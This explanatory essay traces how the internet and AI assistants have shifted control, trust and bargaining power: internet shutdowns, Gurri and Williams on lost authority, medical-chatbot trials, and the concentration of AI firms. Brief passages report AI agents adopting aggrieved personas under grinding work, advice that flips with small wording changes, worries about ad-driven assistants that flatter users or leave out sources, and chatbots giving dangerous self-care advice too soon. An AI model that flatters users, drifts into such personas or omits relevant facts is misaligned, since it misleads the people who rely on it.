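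Bangladesh improved most in the 2026 edition. Its former prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, had regularly cut off the internet during opposition protests, including the 2024 uprising that removed her from power. The country then had its first year without a shutdown since 2016.

### Elected governments and the companies

Elected governments can get much of what they want from companies that already hold people's messages. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about a programme called PRISM, through which the agency obtained users' communications from companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The leak also exposed a separate programme, the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and led Congress to end it in 2015.

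Governments can also press platforms to remove posts. In February 2026, India cut the deadline for platforms to take down content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three. A short deadline encourages platforms to delete posts before fully reviewing them, because trouble with the government is a greater risk than perhaps losing one user annoyed by a wrongful removal.

Informal pressure is harder to prove. American states and social media users accused the Biden administration of coercing platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected their case in 2024 because they hadn't shown that the government had caused the removals they complained of. The court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

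More recently, Vesteinsson reports, American federal agents carried out extensive surveillance of online activists organising against immigration enforcement in Minnesota. In Tennessee, police jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

Laws meant to protect children may also make other internet users easier to identify. By June 2026, policymakers in ten of the 38 countries had proposed, passed or introduced age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content. Some checks require a face scan or an official identity document. In April, Turkey's parliament passed a bill that would run the checks through a government identity system. This would in effect tie each account to a real name, in a country that regularly imprisons people for what they post. Private companies that hold identity records can also suffer breaches.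 In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed 70,000 photos of users' identity documents.

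## Whether experts and journalists lost their authority

A government that can block websites and arrest its critics can stay in control even after people stop believing it. Newspapers, universities and health agencies have much less power to coerce people, so they depend more on their authority. Martin Gurri and Dan Williams both think the internet took away much of that authority, but they disagree about how.

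### A public that rejects without replacing

Gurri, a former CIA analyst of foreign media, published *The Revolt of the Public* in 2014. He told The Intercept (2019) that early in his career, two newspapers were enough to find out how a president's policies were going down in France. His argument has five steps:

1. Governments, newspapers, universities and companies are steep hierarchies from the industrial age. People trusted them partly because they controlled most of the information about their own work.
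2. Around 2000, the amount of information grew so fast that they lost this control.
3. People could then see mistakes, lies and hypocrisy that had once stayed hidden.
4. Angry people found one another online and united around what they opposed, without leaders or a programme.
5. They can discredit institutions but have nothing to put in their place.

The book describes the result as a collision between "a public which will not rule" and institutions that are less and less able to rule. In The Pull Request's *The Prophet of the Revolt*, Gurri says that governments in Israel in 2011 and France in 2019 offered to meet protesters' demands, but the protesters showed little interest in working out what those demands were. Tufekci had blamed similar failures on a lack of organisation, but Gurri puts more weight on motive because he thinks rejection holds these movements together.

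Hungary is a counterexample. The Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) describes how Péter Magyar built a national following on social media by accusing the ruling party of corruption, then defeated the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, in an election. Hungarians were angry with their government, but they also chose a new one when someone organised an alternative.

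Gurri's book gives a second explanation for the loss of trust, separate from the exposure of failures. He writes that "once the monopoly on information is lost, so too is our trust." He argues that when people can find endless evidence for and against any claim, every official judgement starts to look like a selective use of the facts.

The two explanations have different implications for an institution that does its job well. Suppose one health agency makes five serious mistakes a year and another makes one. If the internet exposes every real mistake and nothing else, the careless agency has five scandals and the careful one has one. But if each agency also faces 20 false accusations that the public can't tell from the true ones, the careless agency has 25 scandals and the careful one has 21, so being careful does little for an agency's reputation.

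Guriev and colleagues found that 3G raised approval of governments in the least corrupt countries. This favours exposure as the explanation for the lost trust, since endless conflicting claims should have damaged those governments too. Gurri's theory is harder to test as a whole. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, so much of his book now seems obvious that it is hard to tell whether it predicted anything. Gurri also says that elites had stopped trying to serve the public before the internet arrived, so worse institutions, as well as better-informed citizens, may explain some of the lost trust.

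### Williams on democracy without gatekeepers

Williams, a philosopher, argues in an October 2025 essay republished by Public Seminar that social media did democratise public debate, and that this explains social media's most troubling effects. He considers a society more democratic when its citizens can influence political decisions more equally. By that standard, he thinks, the press, radio and television were very undemocratic, because they widened the audience but left a small elite in control of the content.

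Social media let almost anyone publish, and it let audiences find opinions that editors had refused to carry. Williams thinks people overlook the second effect when they consider only who can now publish.

Williams then argues that elites and voters want different things. He cites research by Laurenz Guenther, which found that on cultural issues such as immigration and crime, the average European voter is as far from the average member of parliament as the average conservative member is from the average socialist member. He adds that most voters know little about politics and have little incentive to learn, so popular opinion includes prejudice and conspiracy theories as well as reasonable conservative views. Once the gatekeepers had gone, people who held these opinions discovered how many others shared them, and populist politicians benefited.

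On this account, changing the algorithms would not help much, because the demand was already there. Williams cites research by Joe Uscinski and others that found belief in conspiracy theories is no more common now than in the past. He ends by writing, "Perhaps democracy can't survive too much democracy." He opposes right-wing populism, unlike Gurri, whom he describes as a Trump supporter.

Williams writes in a second essay, *Let's Not Bring Back The Gatekeepers*, that the evidence linking social media to populism is mostly that the two rose together and that populists do well on the platforms. The European 3G study is stronger evidence of a link, and it fits his account better than Gurri's because populists gained votes and other opposition parties did not.

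Williams probably exaggerates how united the old gatekeepers were. Hostile views of immigration were unwelcome in some newsrooms, but Fox News and the British tabloids brought them to large audiences long before most people used social media.

Gatekeeping by editors and publishers also had benefits. *How many followers would Plato have* accepts that academic publishing was slow and often self-serving, but argues that the old system also sorted ideas, if imperfectly. It argues that ideas now spread online without the name or reasoning of the scholar behind them. Williams agrees that gatekeeping had benefits, but he does not want it back. He thinks institutions that can no longer control public debate have to join it and argue with views they dislike.

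### Can debate be more democratic if a few people dominate it?

Many critics of the platforms say power went to their owners and to a few large accounts. Most people who publish online still have almost no readers, which seems to support these critics against Williams. But his definition concerns influence, and people can have influence by choosing whom to follow, just as voters can through a parliament of a few hundred members.

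Suppose a town has 1,000 newspaper readers, and 300 of them want less immigration. The editor won't print a column arguing for that. The readers all then move to a social network, where one commentator with that view attracts the 300. Attention is highly concentrated, because one person writes and 300 read, but those readers now have a choice the editor had denied them.

If the network's owner then puts the commentator's posts in another 300 people's feeds, half of the commentator's audience is there because of the owner's decision, and the view looks twice as popular as it is. Both accounts are correct in this town, because readers have more choice than they had under the editor and the owner has gained control.

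The disagreement is about how much of a large account's audience comes from popular demand and how much comes from algorithms. Williams thinks popular demand matters much more. The X experiment partly supports each side, because the algorithm cut news organisations' share of the feed by more than half but raised the conservative share of political posts only slightly. *The Leviathan, the Hand, and the Maelstrom*, which criticises Williams, treats social media and the smartphone as a new institution that is still forming. If that is right, they may shape what people want to say and hear, as well as reveal opinions people already held.

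The most prominent American news creators, people who publish news or commentary mainly through social media and video sites, also fit both accounts. According to the Reuters Institute, many used to be television anchors, including Tucker Carlson and Don Lemon. Carlson's online interview with Nick Fuentes, whom many describe as an antisemitic white nationalist, had 7.2 million views on YouTube alone. He would have found it hard to broadcast that interview on Fox, his former employer. Fox has lost control over what he says, but he was already famous when he left.

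In December 2025, Nick Shirley, a 24-year-old YouTuber with no television career, posted a video accusing Somali-run childcare centres in Minnesota of fraud. It had more than 100 million views and led to federal investigations, although there was little evidence for the accusation. An outsider had influenced the government, as Williams's account would predict, but he also had help from the vice-president, JD Vance, who promoted the video.

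### Trust fell long before the web

Americans lost much of their trust in government before they could read about its failures online. Bell (2025), in *Public Trust in Government*, reports that the share who trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time fell from 77% in 1964 to 36% in 1974. Those years included the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal. Guriev and colleagues attribute a much smaller fall, 2.5 points, to a decade of 3G, although their figure comes from a different question asked in many countries.

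One poll in June 1994 put American trust at 17%, and other polls that year put it between 19% and 24%. In September 2025, after nearly everybody had gone online, it was 17% again. The internet may still have kept trust from recovering as it did in the mid-1980s and again in the late 1990s. Trust has stayed low since 2007, but the financial crisis and the partisanship that followed may also have prevented a recovery.

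Much of the change since then depends on who is president. Between May 2024, under Joe Biden, and September 2025, under Donald Trump, trust rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans and fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats. Since Republicans' trust more than doubled, people discovering more failures cannot alone explain the change.

Trust in the news media has fallen more steadily. In the 1970s, 68% to 72% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in it, according to Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*. By 1999 the figure was 55%. It reached a record low of 28% in 2025 and rose to 33% in September 2026, according to Fischer (2026) in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*. Trust therefore fell about 15 points by the end of the 1990s, before social media existed, and about 22 points after that.

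Trust in the media also varies by party. Among Democrats, it rose to a peak of 76% in 2018, when social media was already part of everyday life, before falling to 50%. Among Republicans, it rose from 8% to 22% in the year to September 2026. A general loss of authority caused by too much information would not explain either rise.

Not all institutions have lost trust. *A Crisis of Political Trust?*, by Viktor Valgarðsson, Will Jennings and colleagues, examines surveys from 1958 to 2019. Trust in parliaments and political parties has generally declined around the world, but trust in the civil service, courts and police has been stable or rising, according to PoliSciData's summary. The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world* reports that political trust rose in Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. People in these countries have the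 internet too. These figures contradict Gurri's claim that abundant information undermines every modern institution.

Scientists have also kept most of their authority. *The surprising truth about trust in science* cites an American survey in which more than 80% of people expressed at least some confidence in the scientific community throughout 1973 to 2024, although the share with a great deal of confidence fell sharply in 2022. In a separate survey, the share of people who trusted scientists to act in the public interest fell from 87% in 2020 to 73% three years later, but trust in the police, business leaders and politicians also fell over those years. In January 2026, Pew Research Center put the figure for scientists at 77%, higher than for business leaders or elected officials.

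Gurri sees the pandemic as a striking example of his theory, because people could watch health agencies change their advice on masks and contradict one another. That may explain some of the fall, but not why 90% of Democrats and only 65% of Republicans had confidence in scientists in 2026, since both could see the same record. Another explanation comes from Williams, quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *Status is welcome, agreeable, pleasant, & hard to obtain in the world*, who thinks populists who praise common sense over expertise are giving status to people who feel that experts look down on them. If so, experts could lose authority among these people even when they get the facts right.

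### Where people get their news

News organisations' audiences have shrunk much more than scientists' authority has. Press Gazette reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 international survey, 52% of people said they got news from television, down from 64% five years earlier, and 51% from news websites and apps, down from 63%. Social media and video networks have overtaken both, largely because the older sources declined. The share of people who watch news videos on these networks rose by 14 points to 69%, while the share who watch them on publishers' own sites fell by 10 points to 23%.

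These figures overstate how far people have abandoned professional journalists, because news on social media includes posts by established outlets. The same survey found that 27% of people get news from creators each week, but far fewer rely on them. In the United States, 15% said creators met all or most of their news needs, and 3% used no other news source. In Kenya, where creators are most important, the figures were 33% and about 7%, although the Kenyan sample was younger and more urban than the country's population.

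Creators mostly explain or comment on stories that others have reported. People generally find creators more entertaining and easier to understand than traditional media, but less trustworthy and impartial. A viewer can therefore leave an outlet for a creator while still trusting the outlet more.

Young people are also more likely to move their trust to new sources. In France, Hugo Travers (HugoDécrypte) reaches 28% of people under 35, twice as many as the broadcaster TF1 or the newspaper *Le Figaro*. French people aged 18 to 24 rate news creators as more knowledgeable and more trustworthy than mainstream media. Travers won this audience with short, neutral explanations, so people who reject expertise do not always benefit when old outlets lose authority.

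In Turkey, where the government controls about 90% of the national media, many leading creators are journalists who can no longer work freely for mainstream outlets. The five creators people mentioned most often all criticise the government. These journalists kept or rebuilt their authority after losing their employers' platforms. But in Germany and the Nordic countries, many of the people audiences call creators still work for established news organisations.

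### The patient who has read about it

Medicine is a useful test because doctors have both authority and control. Patients usually believe what doctors tell them, and in most countries they need a doctor to prescribe many drugs or order certain tests. The internet can make patients less likely to believe their doctors without changing what they need doctors to approve.

A patient who has been tired for months may read, correctly, that everyone with a certain rare disease feels tired. If 10 people in a town of 10,000 have the disease and 2,000 others are tired for other reasons, her chance of having it is only 10 in 2,010, or about 0.5%. A doctor is more likely to know how many other things cause tiredness. If the patient concludes that the doctor is ignoring an obvious diagnosis, the doctor loses authority even though the patient is probably wrong.

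A tired patient may insist on a test for a disease that 10 out of 2,010 tired people have. If the test detects every case but gives a positive result for 5% of people without the disease, testing all 2,010 would produce 10 correct positives and 100 false ones. If she tested positive, she would have only a 9% chance of having the disease. People who can easily look up medical facts still need someone who can interpret them.

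By contrast, a patient with a rare disease who has spent years reading research and talking to other patients online may know more about it than a family doctor who has never seen a case. When she does, the doctor rightly loses authority on this subject. The patient has become more capable, and a sensible doctor will use the patient's knowledge.

In both cases, the doctor still decides whether to sign the prescription. A patient who disagrees gains bargaining power only if she can find and afford another doctor who might decide differently. Bringing printed articles to an appointment is also weak evidence that a patient has rejected the doctor's authority, because she is asking what the doctor thinks of them.

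## What AI assistants change for the people who use them

The tired patient who read about a rare disease had found a true fact but didn't know how much weight to give it. An AI assistant, a conversational system that answers questions and increasingly acts for its user, can help her judge that too. It can explain that tiredness has many causes that are more common, ask about her other symptoms and draft questions for her doctor. A search engine leaves that work to the user, so people who were disappointed by the internet have a reason to expect more from AI.

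### From cheap information to cheap intelligence

Andrew Hall (2026), a political economist at Stanford, argues in *Building Political Superintelligence* that if spreading information transformed society, spreading intelligence should transform it more. He starts from Condorcet's account of how printing made information easy to get. AI, he writes, makes "intelligence cheap and easily available", because it can find information for people, analyse it and help them understand it.

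Hall cites research by Snyder and Strömberg on American newspapers as evidence that informed voters improve government. Where papers covered politics more, voters knew more about candidates, and legislators worked harder. But in the Metaketa trials, giving voters facts about their politicians had no detectable effect on how they voted, so a good explanation from an AI assistant may not be enough to change votes either.

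Hall expects more from assistants that act on a user's behalf. One could follow council and school board meetings, warn its user about decisions that affect her, file comments on proposed regulations and claim benefits she never got round to applying for. In principle, people can already do much of this themselves, but few have the time. An assistant can also answer questions about official rules, as McCarthy hoped a program would. He also wanted there to be an official with the power to make exceptions, which an assistant can't provide.

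Hall warns that models favour some political views over others and can rely on poor sources. In Japan, they recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they had access to plenty of text from the party's website but very little from newspapers or other parties. In his experiments, AI agents given repetitive, grinding work were more likely to adopt the persona of aggrieved Marxists. Small changes to the wording of a shareholder proposal could reverse an agent's advice on how to vote. He also points out that companies own the agents, and that no amount of intelligence will settle conflicts over values.

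AI companies have also promised broad benefits. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) quotes OpenAI's early position that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI" but that the company didn't have to share the science. Rehak objects that "democratising" AI in this sense means letting more people use it while its owners keep control. The objection to the word is fair, but people can still become more capable by using a system they don't control.

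The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) cites Hall's essay as an example of writing that makes institutions look too simple. The paper compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which also work by summarising a complicated world. Every summary leaves something out, which can favour one side. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, the grain trade sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers, then mixed poorer grain with just enough good grain to sell it at a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain what was wrong with such a technical system.

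AI models are trained to do well on average, which makes them less reliable in unusual cases. A model that summarises public comments on a regulation will find the complaints that thousands of people share, but may miss the one comment about a problem nobody else had noticed. This is a good reason to expect the gains from AI to be uneven, but a weaker reason to expect them to be small, because someone with a common problem and no adviser could gain a lot from advice that is good on average.

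### Who gains at work

The best-known evidence that AI narrows gaps comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. During customer chats, the assistant used a version of OpenAI's GPT models to suggest replies that agents could edit or ignore.

Support agents who used an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. When the software stopped working, agents who had been using it were still more productive than they had been before they got it, so they had learned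 something from it.

The gains were largest for problems that were relatively rare for each agent. The company's records could still contain enough examples of these problems for a model to learn from, which would not be true of a kind of problem no one had seen before. The result therefore need not contradict the Knight essay, although it seems to.

Higher productivity doesn't necessarily give workers more bargaining power. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring. If a new agent with the assistant can match an experienced one without it, the company has less reason to pay for experience. The best agents may also have helped train their own competition, since the assistant learned from successful agents' conversations and passed their methods on to novices, according to *Verified, not generated* (2026).

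*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a field experiment in Kenya that found the opposite pattern. The experiment followed 640 entrepreneurs for five months. Some got a business mentor on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, while the others got a standard business guide.

The AI mentor had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But according to the published version of the study, entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the research, explains that stronger entrepreneurs were more likely to use advice specific to their business, while weaker ones tended to follow generic recommendations.

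Two café owners can get the same advice from an AI assistant, but the one who already understands her business gets more from it. Suppose both ask how to increase profits, and the assistant suggests cutting prices, advertising more and delivering lunch to the office next door. One owner might cut prices because that is easiest, and lose money if most of her customers would have come anyway. The other might see that the office is the best opportunity.

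*Verified, not generated* offers an explanation that fits both experiments. AI narrows gaps when it supplies reliable expertise that weaker users lack, and widens them when users have to judge its advice themselves. Research on management consultants supports this. GPT-4 improved their work on tasks it could do well, and helped the weaker consultants most. On a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who did not.

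If this is right, better models should narrow gaps on more tasks, because users will have fewer mistakes to catch. It is less clear that they will narrow gaps on questions with no single right answer, such as which business to start or whom to vote for.

People also differ in how well they use AI, and these differences may not follow older inequalities. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without AI. Those with AI did better on average. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who gained, but skill at questioning the AI and checking its output did. People without that skill gained little or did worse. Giving participants maps of the main concepts made their results less unequal. A little guidance mattered as well as access, as it did for the Beijing students.

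### Asking a chatbot about a headache

A patient has to describe the problem as well as judge the answer. Bean and colleagues tested how well people do this in a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read about invented patients and decided what was wrong and what each patient should do. Some used one of three AI models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others could use any other method, and most used a search engine.

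Without human users, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The comparison group identified it in more than 40%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The models alone chose the right action, such as going to urgent care, more than 56% of the time, compared with about 44% for people using them.

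Users often gave the chatbots incomplete information, and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of stroke to GPT-4o. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly recommended immediate care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

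Giving the model more medical knowledge would do little to solve this problem. Suppose a model identifies an illness 95% of the time if the user mentions the decisive symptom, and never otherwise. If half of users mention it, and three-quarters of those who get the right answer accept it, about 36% of users end up with the right diagnosis. Raising the model's accuracy to 100% when users mention the symptom would increase this only to 37.5%. But if the original model asked better questions, so that 90% of users mentioned the symptom, about 64% would end up with the right diagnosis.

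The models in the trial date from 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Star (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026) that the company had withdrawn its model used in the trial. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI's current models were much better at health questions, a claim based on the company's own data.

Outside tests have been less encouraging. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 medical cases. The best model correctly chose between emergency care, ordinary care and self-care 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. Research cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026) found that ChatGPT Health, a version for consumers, understated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overstated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could treat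 at home.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues looked at whether newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked the right questions. They wrote four cases that began with a vague or misleading message. In one, a patient blamed food poisoning for his vomiting but later revealed that he had diabetes and had skipped his insulin. In nine of 12 conversations, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models began the vomiting case by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines.

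A short instruction to ask a few important questions first reduced the number of such conversations from nine to zero. The models could already ask these questions but didn't by default. Hua and colleagues chose their four cases to expose this problem and used scripts instead of real patients, so the results don't show how often it harms anyone. Even without the instruction, the models usually corrected a dangerous plan once the patient mentioned it.

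A Google experiment suggests that better design also helps real patients. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 802 American adults who were preparing to see a doctor. All used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as an ordinary chatbot or in a structured version that asked about their situation, explained what to expect and helped them choose questions for the doctor. Among those who answered a survey, 73.8% of the structured version's users felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the ordinary chatbot's. Doctors who didn't know which version they were reviewing also rated the structured version's help as more thorough.

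Only about half of the conversations led to a completed survey, and feeling prepared doesn't mean a patient got better treatment. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether either chatbot was better than a search engine. But the structured version made up for some differences in users' skill by asking for the information it needed, so patients didn't have to know what was important before they started.

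### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI adds to the internet for people learning practical skills. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus. Researchers worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, so they don't want this kind of capability to spread evenly.

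Half the participants could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models of summer 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

People with AI did get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In growing cells, where AI seemed to help most, people with AI finished about six days sooner and 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. Across all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

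So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from the best models. The trial is more useful as evidence about why knowledge alone may not be enough. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because videos can show how to handle equipment. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

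### More people using AI, with unequal results

AI is already a common source of advice. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, in which 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or another provider. An older American survey found that 36% of adults had basic health literacy or less. People with low health literacy may have the most to gain from a plain explanation, but they may also find it hardest to describe their symptoms or spot a mistake.

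Money may add to the inequality, because companies charge for fuller access to their best models. The experiments in Kenya, in the laboratory and with the public don't measure this effect, because researchers provided the AI and participants didn't have to choose between free and paid versions. Hall cites Anthropic research suggesting that experienced users are also better at getting what they want from AI.

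AI seems to help some newcomers get started. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined records of more than 12.8 million new firms in China. After the release of ChatGPT, more firms opened in areas with stronger AI skills, and small and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for the whole increase. These areas may have had other advantages too, and a new firm may not succeed. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that AI made it easier for people to launch products alone, but that teams still produced the best ones. Cheap publishing similarly let many more writers get started, but a few still had most of the readers.

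### When both sides have an assistant

In most of these studies, nobody was working against the user. But a patient in a dispute with a health insurer has an opponent that can also use AI. According to the Knight essay, established companies will likely use the technology to "deepen moats rather than drain them".

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year, each worth $400. A patient who appeals has a 50% chance of winning, so an appeal is worth $200 on average. But it takes $250 worth of her time, so nobody appeals.

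Suppose patients now get AI assistants that cut the cost of an appeal to $20. All 1,000 appeal, and half win. The insurer pays out $200,000, plus $150 to review each appeal, so it has little left to gain from refusing valid claims.

Then the insurer gets an AI assistant. Reviewing an appeal now costs the insurer $5, and its better-argued replies cut patients' chance of winning to 20%. Patients are still better off than when nobody had AI. But the insurer's staff no longer have to find the grounds for each refusal themselves, so the insurer can refuse 2,000 valid claims instead of 1,000.

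| | Insurer's gain from wrongful refusals | Patients' loss, including the cost of appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an assistant | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Only patients have one | $50,000 | $220,000 |
| Both have one | $315,000 | $340,000 |
| Both have one, and the insurer refuses twice as many claims | $630,000 | $680,000 |

In the last row, patients have lost more than they did before anyone had AI, even though each patient can now write a much better appeal.

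These numbers are invented, and there is reason to expect a better result for patients. The insurer already had lawyers and doctors to help with its letters, while most patients had nobody, so the same tool may help patients more. But an insurer handles thousands of disputes and can learn which replies make people give up. If patients' assistants are as sensitive to wording as the agent in Hall's shareholder experiment, the insurer might also learn to phrase refusals so that the assistants recommend accepting them.

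The outcome also depends on who decides the appeals. Suppose an independent reviewer upheld every valid claim, however well the insurer argued. Patients would get all their money back for $20 each, and the insurer would lose money on every wrongful refusal. The patients' assistants would still be important, because without them an appeal would take $250 worth of time and many people would not bother.

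## Who controls the assistants

The patient and the insurer would probably get their assistants from the same few companies. At the end of May 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Google's Gemini had 662 million and Anthropic's Claude had 245 million, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). By the autumn, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google reported more than a billion monthly Gemini app users. Whether these companies gain the kind of control Google has over search depends partly on which causes of platform concentration also apply to assistants.

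### What keeps people with one assistant

Network effects between users are much weaker for assistants. A messaging service is useless to someone whose friends aren't on it, but an assistant can draft an appeal just as well if nobody else uses it. A rival can therefore win customers one at a time. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites fell from about 76% to 53% in a year. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar fall in ChatGPT's share of the app market, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026.

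ChatGPT looks more dominant when measured by sessions than by monthly users or web visits. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives it 46.4% of monthly users in May and 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots in October. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives it over 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month counts as one user of each but accounts for about 300 ChatGPT sessions and one Gemini session. The estimates come from different companies with different methods, so the gap between them is only rough. If the sessions figure is right, many people have tried a rival but still take most of their questions to ChatGPT.

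Upfront cost is a bigger obstacle for AI companies than it was for websites. If a company spends £1 billion training a model, that comes to £2 per user with 500 million users, but £200 per user with five million. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* points out that the computing equipment behind a leading model shuts out everyone except the largest companies and states. Nick Davis set up his boycott website in 2004 without equipment on that scale.

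Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main counterweight, because their users don't have to pay for the training. The best ones are some months behind the leading closed models. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) doubt that open models will spread power by themselves, because closed models may keep their lead and people may still need capital to use or profit from open ones.

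Being a few months behind matters more for some tasks than others. Last spring's model can explain a lease to a tenant almost as well as a newer one, but she may lose a dispute if the letting company has this autumn's. Open-weight models therefore increase people's capability more than their bargaining power against a richer opponent. They do give people some bargaining power against the AI companies, because customers can switch to a slightly worse product that nobody can withdraw.

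Defaults and existing audiences favour the old platforms. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that these companies already have users for their assistants and can improve the assistants with data on how those users work. Google can show an AI answer above its search results to people who never chose Gemini. This may help explain why Gemini now has about a quarter of chatbot visits, though improvements in the model may also have contributed. A newcomer can still attract users without a comparable default, as ChatGPT did in its early days.

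Personal data could make it harder to switch assistants than to switch search engines. ChatGPT can refer to a user's past conversations, and Gemini can draw on her search history. Suppose she would need ten hours to explain her work, health and family to a new assistant, and values her time at £15 an hour. A rival would have to be worth £150 more to her before she switched. The more she uses an assistant, the more she would have to explain again, so its heaviest users are the hardest to win over. But unlike someone leaving a social network, she doesn't need her friends to move too. If she could take her records with her, she would avoid most of the work of switching.

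Advertising has also reached AI assistants. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes ChatGPT as "quietly filling with ads". OpenAI says adverts do not influence its answers, but an opinion piece on ArcaMax argues that advertisers don't need to change any particular answer, because a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to build an assistant that flatters them. This is a prediction based on incentives, which researchers could test by comparing the answers that paying and non-paying users get to the same questions.

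### One answer instead of ten links

A search engine ranks links, but a user can see who wrote each page and choose another. An assistant also selects sources, leaves out some of their content and words the answer. Suppose seven of ten articles about a planned bypass support it and three report a risk of flooding. A biased search engine could push those three to the bottom of the page, where a determined reader would still find them. An assistant could leave out the flood risk, and the reader might never know to ask about it.

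The user can question the answer and ask for the best case against the bypass. Companies therefore have more control over what people see first than over what they can eventually find out. But many people stop at the first answer. The Argument cites Pew research from March 2025 in which people were half as likely to click on a link when Google showed an AI summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of searches with a summary, compared with 16% of those without one.

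The Argument also reports figures from early 2026 in which the share of searches without a click rose from 54% to 72% when a summary appeared, so the share that sent a reader elsewhere fell by nearly two-fifths, from 46% to 28%. Chatbots have not made up for these losses. *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits* (locaihost_data, 2026) estimates that only 0.52% of visits to the 1,000 most popular websites in September 2026 came from chatbots, while 28 times as many came from unpaid search results.

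Roper (2026) reports in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* that Google has also tested rewriting publishers' headlines in its results. One media executive objected that a company doing this is no longer just organising the web but "intervening in our journalism".

Vincent and colleagues explain why publishers are in a weak position. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the profit goes to whoever can collect and process it on a large scale. A newspaper might spend £20,000 investigating a hospital, and an assistant could then give the findings to anyone who asks. If only that newspaper refused to let an AI company use its work, the company could rely on other papers, but if most of the country's newspapers refused together, the company's assistant would have little news to offer.

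They therefore want journalists, researchers and artists to bargain collectively over the use of their work, and regulators to clarify when competition law allows this. Like the fishing cooperatives in Kerala, collective bargaining would change the consequences of refusing. It would work less well for facts that an AI company could get from someone outside the group.

### When an owner changes the answers

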